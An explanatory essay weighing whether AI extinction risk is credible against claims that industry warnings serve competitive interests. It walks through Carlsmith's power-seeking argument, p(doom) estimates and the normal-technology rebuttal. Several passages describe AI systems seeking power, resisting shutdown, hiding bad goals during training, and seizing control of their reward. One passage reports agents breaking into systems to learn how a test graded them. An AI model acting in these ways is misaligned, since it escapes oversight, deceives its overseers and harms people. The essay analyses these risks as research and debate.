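# Is the Concern That AI Could Cause Human Extinction Credible, and Do Competitive Motives Count Against It?

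## The claim and the words used to discuss it

Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), and the heads of several companies that build it, believe that future AI systems could cause the extinction of the human species. Others think the danger remote, or suspect the companies of having commercial reasons to talk about it. The argument reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on steering and controlling future systems, backed him: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years, according to Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*

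The usual reply came before the end of the month. Townhall's *What's Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026) argued that the leading companies "want to slow down their competition and crush any startups". Licences, mandatory evaluations and approved auditors all carry fixed costs that a large company can afford but a tiny startup cannot. Times Leader's *Apply time-tested wisdom to new challenges from AI*, a reprinted Las Vegas Review-Journal editorial, uses the standard term for this, regulatory capture, which means regulation that has come to serve the firms it governs instead of the public. Townhall is a conservative American site, but the charge is not limited to one political camp. Ahmed (2026) made much the same case in Britain's Byline Times, in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*.

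### Three questions in one exchange

Hubinger and the Townhall columnist could both be right, because Hubinger's claim is about what AI may do, while the columnist's is about why executives speak as they do and which laws would suit them. The columnist even grants that the executives' fears "may be sincere". A warning can be true even if the people giving it profit from it, as when a smoke alarm company warns about fires.

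Their exchange mixes three questions that call for different evidence: how large the risk is, why people warn of it, and what should be done. The size of the risk depends on what AI systems will be able to do, what goals they will pursue, and whether people can stop them. Evidence about motives includes what the people and firms giving the warnings stand to gain, and what they said before they had anything to sell. What should be done depends partly on the size of the risk, but also on what people would have to give up for a remedy, whether it would work, and what rivals would do in the meantime.

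People combine the answers in almost every possible way. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "aren't faking it", but left open whether they were right about the technology. The former congressman Adam Kinzinger, in *AI Could Be Dangerous. I Am Just As Wary Of The Tech CEOs*, takes the warnings seriously but distrusts the executives who now repeat them, because of their financial stake in the outcome.

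People who agree about the danger can also disagree about the remedy. Coxon wrote that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* Amodei wants companies to slow down but not stop. A third person could accept everything Coxon says about the danger and still oppose any slowdown, arguing that China would continue anyway.

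### Extinction, disempowerment, existential catastrophe

Extinction means the death of every human being. People live all over the planet in very different circumstances, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill them all. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why nobody would survive, adapt or recover. Under the paper's definition, a population that could no longer have children would not yet be extinct.

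Disempowerment means the permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future, with or without mass death. People might live on, even in material comfort, with no say in where civilisation was heading and no realistic way to regain it. This could happen without any violent event, if governments and firms handed over one decision after another to AI systems until nobody could take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation is not disempowerment as long as people keep the power to reverse it.

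An existential catastrophe is extinction or an equally permanent loss, such as disempowerment. Even a terrible collapse of civilisation that left survivors would qualify only if they had no prospect of recovery.

Writers often use the narrowest of these words in place of the widest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three schools and calls one the "extinction doctrine". According to the paper, its adherents expect humanity to lose control of AI and then either go extinct or be permanently disempowered. A reader who saw only the label would take it as a prediction that everyone will die.

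### Superintelligence, misalignment, loss of control

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Amadori and colleagues note that some writers reserve the word for AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. Both senses describe AI more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most of the tasks people now do.

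Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers and users did not intend. It can arise because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. Training repeatedly adjusts a system towards results that score well, and the system may learn an aim that produces good scores in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Misalignment does not require consciousness or ill will. Sienicki and Sienicki think the popular question of whether AI will hate humanity is a poor guide to the danger, because a system with no feelings could still do harm while completing a badly specified task.

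Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. A system can be misaligned without any loss of control. For example, if a chatbot flatters its users when its developer wanted candour, the developer can retrain or withdraw it. Loss of control can also be temporary. If a rogue program spread through part of the internet and engineers took a month to remove it, people would have lost control of that program during that time, but not of humanity's future.

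One familiar route to extinction involves all of these: developers build a superintelligence, it turns out to be misaligned, people find they cannot stop it, and everyone dies. Each step needs its own argument, because evidence for an early step, such as evidence that AI systems sometimes pursue unintended goals, does not establish a later one. Other routes skip some of the steps. For example, people could use an AI system to design a biological weapon, and the system would be doing what its users asked.

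The most serious warnings concern systems that do not yet exist. Hubinger called the risk from current models low, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic araştırmacısı*, a Turkish report on his posts. He worried about what would happen once AI can improve itself. The failings of today's chatbots therefore do not refute him, although they may be relevant to how soon such systems could arrive.

### What a p(doom) measures

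People in the field often state their view as a p(doom), short for "probability of doom", which is the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe. There is no standard method for calculating it. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains, each figure is a personal judgment about matters such as how fast AI will develop, how hard alignment will be, and how well governments will respond. People also define doom differently. Some mean literal extinction, while others, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes, include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Their estimates may also cover different periods, and some assume that somebody will build superintelligence while others allow for the chance that nobody will.

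Estimates of 10 percent or more can refer to different outcomes. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills every human being within ten years at "more than 10 percent". Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about a broader outcome, and more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in the wording that Alexander (2026) quotes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. That wording has no deadline, and it includes futures in which billions of people go on living.

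A respondent might give 1 percent to extinction at any time and 9 percent to disempowerment that leaves people alive. These add up to a p(doom) of 10 percent, so in conversation this person and Hubinger would seem to hold nearly the same view. But Hubinger was answering whether everyone will be dead within a decade, and the respondent's figure for that can be no higher than 1 percent, less than a tenth of his. Hubinger's own p(doom) must be at least as high as the figure he gave, but it could be higher, because it also covers later extinction and other forms of existential catastrophe.

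*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models how AI might affect growth and survival together, finds that two scenarios can have the same p(doom) and still differ widely in economic growth and human welfare. Definitions do not explain all the disagreement, though, because some estimates are too far apart for any choice of wording to reconcile. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99 percent with the view of Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, that the probability is effectively zero.

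### The 2023 statement and the calls for a slower pace

The best-known public expression of the concern is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco. Its signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Many other signatories did not run AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed as professors. So did Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng, who lead research institutes in Beijing. Bill Gates, the climate scientist Alan Robock and Angela Kane,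 a former head of disarmament at the United Nations, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) states that the organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact and that leaders from Meta had not signed.

The sentence commits its signatories to little. It contains no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about, and it proposes no law. Someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand could sign it, and so could someone who thought it was one in two. The press release went further. Its headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about size, whereas the signatories had endorsed a claim about priority. The list does show that serious concern extended well beyond the companies' employees in 2023. Suspicion of the companies is just as old. *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (Los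 Angeles Times, 2023), published the same day, included in its headline the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

In 2023 Amodei signed the statement but saw little sense in slowing down, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By the summer of 2026 he had changed his mind. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the United States government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development. On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the research that produces better AI, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps)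 had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Altman agreed, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis spoke of the "right path forward". Musk, however, thought research itself was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies might instead hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. President Trump, the Chinese authorities and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the fears. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) quotes Huang calling them "made up".

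### What "credible" means

In ordinary speech, both a witness and a claim can be credible. A witness is credible if people have grounds to trust what he says. A claim is credible if there are good grounds for taking it seriously, whoever makes it, so even an untrustworthy person can make a credible claim. The concern about extinction is credible in the second sense if there are reasons and evidence for it that an informed, disinterested person could not dismiss. An informed person is familiar with how AI systems work and with the best objections to the concern. A disinterested person has nothing to gain or lose from the answer, which rules out both the head of an AI company and an investor who would lose money if governments slowed the industry down.

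A concern can meet this standard without being true or even probable. A doctor who finds a lump may have a credible concern about cancer and order a biopsy, knowing that most such lumps are harmless. If the biopsy finds no cancer, the concern was still credible when she raised it. Sienicki and Sienicki take a similar position on AI. They argue that the extreme outcomes "deserve examination" but should not be treated as established forecasts, because many of the scenarios depend on capabilities that no system has yet shown.

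A claim can still fail this standard. The concern would not be credible if it rested on a plain error about how AI systems work, if a step in the argument contradicted well-established facts, or if its only support were the word of the people who raise it. Meeting the standard does not settle how large the risk is, since a risk of one in a thousand could meet it, as could a risk of one in three.

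## The case that advanced AI could cause human extinction

People who think AI could cause human extinction usually reason in five steps. Companies will be able to build systems more capable than people, and they will have strong incentives to do so. Their training methods will not reliably give those systems the intended goals. A system with almost any wrong goal will have reasons to gain power, and it could overpower the people who try to stop it.

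Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) works through a version of this argument in detail. He wrote it as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and first made it public in April 2021. He adds a sixth step, that humanity's permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, and gives each step a probability. His conclusion is about disempowerment. It leaves open whether anyone would survive, which depends on physical matters such as weapons, disease and the food supply.

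### Building systems more capable than people

The human brain is a physical object that can do science, plan strategy and persuade people. Machines that do these things are therefore physically possible, and there is no obvious reason to think evolution has reached the upper limit of these abilities.

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties, none of which requires superintelligence. The systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans, using a model of the world. That model is good enough for them to predict what they could do with more power, or what would happen if someone tried to switch them off. AlphaGo, the program that defeated champions at the board game Go, could plan, but its model covered only the game.

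A sceptic can accept all this and still object that the brain shows only that such machines are possible, not that anyone will build one this century or that present methods lead there. Carlsmith largely agrees, which is why in 2021 he put the chance that such systems would be feasible and affordable before 2070 at 65 percent. But he adds that the difficulty of forecasting does not justify assuming a very low number, and he regards anything below about 10 percent as "weirdly confident". Many researchers expect the technology sooner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047.

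The second step is that firms have an incentive to build AI that can plan, even if nobody wants the danger that comes with it. A firm that wants a machine to run a factory or manage a long series of experiments needs one that can plan months ahead and cope with surprises. In Carlsmith's comparison, if carpenters could only make flammable tables, customers who wanted tables would give them a reason to make flammable ones.

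Still, instead of agents, firms might prefer thousands of narrow tools that translate, classify or design without planning anything. A system that was brilliant at cancer research but useless at hacking and persuasion could be just as good for curing cancer and much less dangerous. This objection accounts for most of the 20 percent chance Carlsmith allows that the incentives will be weak. He replies that people and institutions have long-term aims, and that competition will push them to automate more and more of the work of pursuing those aims.

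### Why intelligence does not guarantee good goals

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would not necessarily be wise enough to be good. His orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, can vary independently, so a mind of almost any ability could, in principle, have almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal, whatever the goal is. Carlsmith gives the example of a program designed to lose at chess. If its designers make it more intelligent, it gets better at losing and does not start trying to win.

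A very capable system would probably understand what people want, but understanding a value is different from holding it. A con artist, for example, understands honesty well and uses that understanding to deceive people.

The orthogonality thesis covers only what is possible in principle. In practice, intelligence and good goals might still go together, for instance because developers manage to train for both. Carlsmith acknowledges this and credits the point to the philosopher David Chalmers. The thesis therefore implies only that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Anyone who thinks bad goals are likely has to argue from the way developers train their systems.

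### How training can produce the wrong goal

In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, described an AI system that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted it to finish the race, but they rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. This seemed close enough, since a boat that races well hits many targets. Instead, the system learned to score by driving in circles and hitting the same few targets repeatedly.

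The score was a measurable proxy for what the researchers wanted. A proxy works as long as the easiest way to raise the score is to do what they intended, and a more capable system is better at finding other ways. Ratings by human judges have the same weakness, because they reward work that looks good to the judge. When the work is too complicated for the judge to follow, a system can earn a high rating by hiding a fault.

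Even if developers reward exactly what they want, the system may learn to pursue something else. Suppose they train a system to solve mazes and reward it only when it reaches the exit. If every training maze has a green arrow beside the exit, the system may learn to look for green arrows instead. Its training record would not show which goal it had learned, but in a maze with the arrow somewhere else, a system looking for arrows would go past the exit. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures that want sex and status and use contraception.

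An obvious objection is that people noticed the circling boat and could change the score. A system only needs to behave acceptably in the situations it will meet, even if its goals are imperfect, and developers can train it heavily against seizing power. They can also search for situations that expose a bad goal, and they may learn to identify a system's goals from its internal workings. Carlsmith thinks it would be very hard to build a system that never sought power under any circumstances. But he gave only a 40 percent chance that building a system that behaves acceptably in practice would be much harder than building a dangerous one that people still wanted to use.

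This kind of correction requires somebody to notice the failure, and a capable system might hide it. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), one precondition of the danger is that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system that knew this and had a goal of its own could behave well during training in order to be released. Carlsmith calls this a "fairly specific behavior" and is unsure how common it would be; experiments on existing models provide some evidence. More simply, a company might release a system it has doubts about because the system is profitable or because a rival is about to release one too.

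### Why a misaligned system would seek power

Carlsmith imagines a misaligned system that manages an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one town when its designers wanted it to supply two. People could be hurt, but engineers would find and fix the fault. The system would be far more dangerous if it tried to stop them.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give an agent the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being shut down. Bostrom developed the idea from a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. An agent that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to sell shoes will both do better if they continue to exist, keep their current goals, and have more money and computing power. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which cannot do so if it is switched off. A system could therefore resist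 shutdown just to finish its task, without fearing death or having a built-in desire for power.

OpenAI saw a very simple form of this when it trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them, but both teams learned to take control of blocks and ramps because the team that controlled them tended to win. The hiders even learned to lock away ramps they had no use for, so that the seekers could not climb over the hiders' walls. This was a small game, and its designers were not trying to discourage such behaviour.

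Steven Pinker and others have objected that many intelligent people show no interest in power. Carlsmith answers that this has much to do with their circumstances. Most people are about as capable as those around them, live under laws, and have moral scruples. What they seek also depends partly on how easily they can get it. Few would devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to collect a cheque for a billion dollars.

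A better objection is that a system can have a reason to seek power and still not seek it. It might pursue a bad goal but never consider plans that involve seizing power, because its training had discouraged such plans. It might also care only about results in the next hour, which would leave little time for a takeover to help. Carlsmith thinks such systems are possible and would be "great news". He doubts that they would be easy to make, since a system would have to understand how power could serve its goal and yet consistently ignore that option. He also says his concepts are among the most likely to mislead at this step, because words like "planning" and "objective" may fit real AI systems only loosely. So instrumental convergence supports a prediction about agents that plan thoroughly and care about the long run, but the support is weaker for systems that do neither.

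### Why people might fail to stop it

An AI system that sought power would have some advantages over a human conspirator. It could copy itself onto other computers, and the copies could share information faster than any group of people. It could steal or earn money, pay people to do things for it, break into other systems and persuade officials to trust it. If people were about to shut it down, or were using resources it wanted, harming them could help it achieve its goals.

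But an AI system that sought power could still struggle to get it. Governments, companies and armies have more resources than any individual, and a system that outperforms the best human expert might still lose to a large organisation equipped with other, well-behaved AI systems. People also learn from accidents. Carlsmith expects a number of smaller failures first, perhaps including systems that steal money or take over infrastructure, and each would give governments a reason to tighten the rules. Several countries cut back nuclear power after serious accidents, and scientists have largely avoided human cloning.

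Carlsmith replies that a system with long-term goals might cooperate for years, until it judged that it could succeed, so small failures would not reveal its goals. He adds that a safe design might cost more or perform worse, in which case developers who used it would fall behind those who did not. He also points out that learning from accidents takes time, which people may not have.

Time could be short because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. If a company's AI can do the work of its researchers, the company can run many copies day and night. Those copies could build a system that is better at research, which would then build its successor sooner. Rendall and colleagues note that the loop could extend beyond software to chip design and then to chip factories. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei treated the first stage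 as already under way.

Suppose it takes two years after a serious accident to investigate, agree on new rules and enforce them. If a new generation of AI arrives every two years, the rules come into force when the systems are one generation ahead of those that caused the accident. If AI research makes a new generation possible every three months, the systems are eight generations ahead, and the rules may be of no use for them. Faster progress would also turn the modest advantage of a system or company six months ahead of everyone else into a large one.

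The loop may be weaker than this suggests. Research needs computing power and experiments as well as ideas, some experiments can't be sped up, and each further improvement may be harder to find than the last. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility of an "intelligence explosion" seriously, but they cite the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* as one of the best arguments against it. These considerations count heavily against progress that accelerates without limit, but less against the point about correction, which requires only a few years in which AI improves faster than institutions can respond.

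### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith's figures are personal judgments, and he asked readers to hold them "very lightly". Each is the probability that a premise is true if all the earlier premises are true. These are his figures from April 2021, with the result of multiplying them one by one.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build the relevant systems | 65% | 65% |
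| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that will not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that people still want to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
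| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The damage in premise 4 is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Premise 6 may seem too obvious to need a probability, but someone could think that the AI systems would create a good future of their own. Carlsmith replies that humanity might one day choose to share power with AI, but that losing it by accident would be very different.

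Because the total is a product, changing one premise changes it in proportion. Doubling premise 3 to 80 percent raises the total to about 10 percent, and being certain that the systems will be feasible by 2070 raises it to about 8 percent. A reader who trusts institutions to contain the damage, and so lowers premise 5 from 40 percent to 4 percent, gets about 0.5 percent. Raising premise 6 to certainty makes almost no difference.

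Lowering the probability of one premise can bring the total close to zero, but raising just one cannot make the total very large. Even if premise 3 or premise 5 were certain, the total would be about 13 percent. Reaching 50 percent or more requires being more pessimistic than Carlsmith about several premises. For example, assigning 90 percent to all six gives 53 percent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values throughout, his total ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent.

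In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate for 2070 had risen above 10 percent, but he gave no new figures for the individual premises. In November 2025 he left Open Philanthropy for a job at Anthropic. Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) gives a "double-digit" chance that the technology such companies are building will destroy "the entire future of the human species". That statement has no deadline and covers more than his six premises, so it does not directly update the 5 percent.

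### Does multiplying give the wrong answer?

Several readers thought that Carlsmith's method understated the risk. One commenter on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* questioned his use of 5 percent as the total risk from power-seeking AI, since it covered only scenarios in which all six premises held. Carlsmith accepts that a catastrophe could happen without some of them. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive. He therefore regards 5 percent as a lower limit and suggested adding a percentage point or two.

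Another complaint is that psychological biases make people's estimates too low. People are reluctant to write down 99 percent, and the error compounds when the premises are multiplied together. Someone who privately thinks each of six premises is 99 percent likely should arrive at 94 percent, but if he writes 90 percent for each, he gets 53 percent. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. The right figure for premise 5 is the chance of disempowerment in a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and earlier warnings have failed to prevent it. A reader who pictures today's world will probably give too low a figure.

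*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* finds a bias in how Carlsmith frames the argument. Carlsmith lists the things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe to occur, so people are safe if any one of them doesn't happen. He could equally have listed the things that must all go right for people to survive: the systems must have acceptable goals, nobody careless may build one that doesn't, and this must remain true as the systems improve. Under that framing, survival, rather than catastrophe, depends on many conditions. The review compares this objection to one by Nate Soares, a long-standing critic of the AI companies' plans.

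The same method can also make the risk look too large. Someone who thinks a premise has a 1 percent chance of being true, but says 10 percent to sound more open-minded, makes the final estimate ten times higher. Each premise may also contain unstated premises, and each of those would lower the estimate. Carlsmith himself suspects that his estimate may be too high, because his scenario is a very specific story about the future, such stories usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discusses the subject with share his concern about AI.

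He replies to both sides that leaving an argument in one piece does not remove the problem, because someone who estimates the chance of catastrophe directly can easily forget how many things have to happen first. As a check, he compressed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He admits the check is weak, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

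A later survey shows how much the procedure can matter. In 2023 the firm Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports that their overall figure for the whole argument was about 1 percent, while the product of their median answers to the premises was about 0.2 percent. Some of that gap may be a statistical effect, since the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' products. Even so, a fivefold difference is a good reason to treat any such estimate as a rough guide.

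### The stronger claim: death by default

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone, anywhere, builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's, everyone will die. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, and Soares is its president.

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is conditional, so it allows for a good chance of survival if nobody builds such a system. Assuming Carlsmith's first two premises are true makes his estimate comparable to theirs. His other four premises then give about a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, while Yudkowsky and Soares regard it as close to certain. Part of the gap exists because Carlsmith includes much weaker systems. But Soares was already far more pessimistic in 2021, when he reviewed Carlsmith's report and put the chance of catastrophe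 by 2070 above 77 percent.

Much of their reasoning follows the steps above, but they are more confident of each one. Developers grow AI systems through training and do not understand what results. The systems' goals will be by-products of training, as a taste for sweeteners without calories is a by-product of evolution, and almost no possible goal is best achieved by keeping people alive. A superintelligence would find other uses for the matter and energy that human life requires. They do not claim to know how it would defeat us, but they think we can predict that it would, just as a beginner can predict that he will lose to the best chess program without being able to predict its moves.

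They are nearly certain because they believe there will be no second attempt. Engineers normally make things safe by learning from failures. With a superintelligence, they argue, safety methods must work the first time the system is strong enough to defeat humanity, and all earlier practice will have been on weaker systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares infer which goals are likely from the range of goals that are possible, and this step can be challenged. Most possible arrangements of metal are not aeroplanes, yet factories reliably produce aeroplanes because they do not arrange metal at random. Developers do not choose an AI system's goals at random either. They train it on human writing and select for helpful behaviour, and even a partial concern for people might be enough to keep them alive. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that aircraft engineers understand what they are building, and that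 good behaviour in a weak system tells us little about its aims once it can do as it likes. That is a serious reason for worry, but it supports "we could not be confident of surviving" much better than "we would almost certainly die", because if we do not know a system's goals, we also do not know whether they would be fatal.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. It compared LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, with Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control is impossible. Both regarded extinction as unacceptable, and they agreed about the current state of the technology. They disagreed about how fast AI's abilities would grow and, as in the earlier dispute over second chances, about whether people could recover from failures.

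### Hinton's and Bengio's reasons

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped invent the methods behind modern AI, and neither relies on the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. Hinton came to think that machines could surpass people sooner than he had expected because digital minds can share knowledge much faster than brains can. A person has to explain what she learns to others slowly, in words, while thousands of identical copies of an AI system can each study something different and combine what they have learned directly, by averaging the changes to their internal settings. He adds that there are few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and that a system able to set its own intermediate goals would soon find that having more control helps with nearly all of them.

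Hinton's comparison is suggestive, but few creatures in nature have designed another, so the lack of precedents is weak evidence about what designers can do. His point about copying is stronger because it concerns how the machines work.

Bengio's 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise* describes two routes to a rogue AI. In one, developers train a system to maximise a reward, and it discovers that the surest way to a high reward is to take control of the mechanism that delivers it. It would then have a reason to stop people from taking that control back. In the other, a person who wants to cause destruction gives a sufficiently capable system a destructive goal, which could happen even if its training went as intended. Better alignment would not prevent this, and a single user might be enough.

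## The case that the danger is remote or poorly supported

Critics of the extinction argument rarely reject all of it. Some doubt that present methods will produce machines much more capable than people. Others accept that such machines may be built, but doubt that they would gain power or that people would fail to stop them. Rapid progress in AI could refute the doubts about capability without refuting those about power and control. A separate complaint, that the warnings distract from the harm AI does today, has no bearing on the size of the risk.

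### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known rival view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they do not mean minor. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species and expect its effects on society to unfold over decades.

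Their reason is that a new AI method changes little by itself. Somebody has to turn it into a product, people have to decide to use it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Electric power did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because the gains came only when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Where mistakes could do serious harm, caution slows adoption further. The American firm Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the firm's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Even popular tools can play a small part in people's work. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

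If this is right, people will put AI in charge of dangerous tasks only after it has performed reliably on safer ones, and regulators will have years to respond to early failures.

A dangerous system might not need wide adoption. The company that builds a model can use it at once, and recursive self-improvement would begin inside such companies, where hospitals' caution makes no difference. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, and much less while companies develop it. In July 2026, however, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was still testing the agents and no customer had adopted them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that the agents were trying to find out how the test graded them. One could answer that giving an agent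 tools and a route to the internet is already a kind of deployment. But then the precautions have to begin in the laboratory, and slow adoption elsewhere offers much less protection.

### Capability, power and ordinary defences

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so the fair comparison is between an AI system alone and people who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI alone to greatly outperform people who use it in relatively few real tasks. They do not expect it to do so in forecasting events such as elections, or in persuading people to act against their own interests.

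These predictions can be tested, but a fair test of persuasion is hard to arrange. Experimenters can measure whether a chatbot talks someone into giving a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so success would not show that the chatbot could talk an engineer into releasing a dangerous system.

Comparing AI with people who use AI is reassuring only if those people can trust their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess, a person paired with a strong program can hardly do better than follow its advice. If the same became true of computer security, human defenders would be only as safe as the AI advising them, and the dispute is about whether such systems can be trusted.

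People do not have to give capable systems power, however. Security engineers already limit each program to the files and tools its task requires. They can also add automatic cut-offs, make actions reversible and use simpler, more reliable systems to monitor the capable ones. Defences outside the AI system help too. For example, firms that sell materials that could be used to make biological weapons can screen their orders, whether a person or a machine places them.

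Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary testing would also catch systems with badly wrong goals. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

The best reply is Carlsmith's point that a system aware of its situation could behave well in every small test and still have dangerous aims. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an important engineering problem. They say developers can look inside a system and use other AI systems to detect deceit. But this works only if detection improves at least as fast as the ability to deceive, and nothing in the history of electricity or factories shows that it will.

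"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the uncertainty comes from gaps in our knowledge that research could fill. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it was not, and further measurements settled the matter. Research might likewise show that the true risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero. That is a good reason to do the research, but it does not make the risk small in the meantime. Astronomers also had instruments that could answer their question, whereas nobody can yet measure an AI system's goals as reliably.

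*p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), an essay in the Breakthrough Journal, supports the normal view with the history of environmental alarms. Its two writers claim no expertise in AI, but they have spent much of their careers examining predictions of disaster from climate change and nuclear power. They find that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that workable remedies are more readily available. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but it is weaker for AI than for power stations because an AI system, unlike a power station, could plan to get around its operators.

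### What Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They clarified this in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, after many readers took the normal-technology view as a prediction that AI would stop improving. Neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough is therefore evidence for or against their view. They think self-improvement would not change this, because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, such as the need for permission to run a bank or test a drug.

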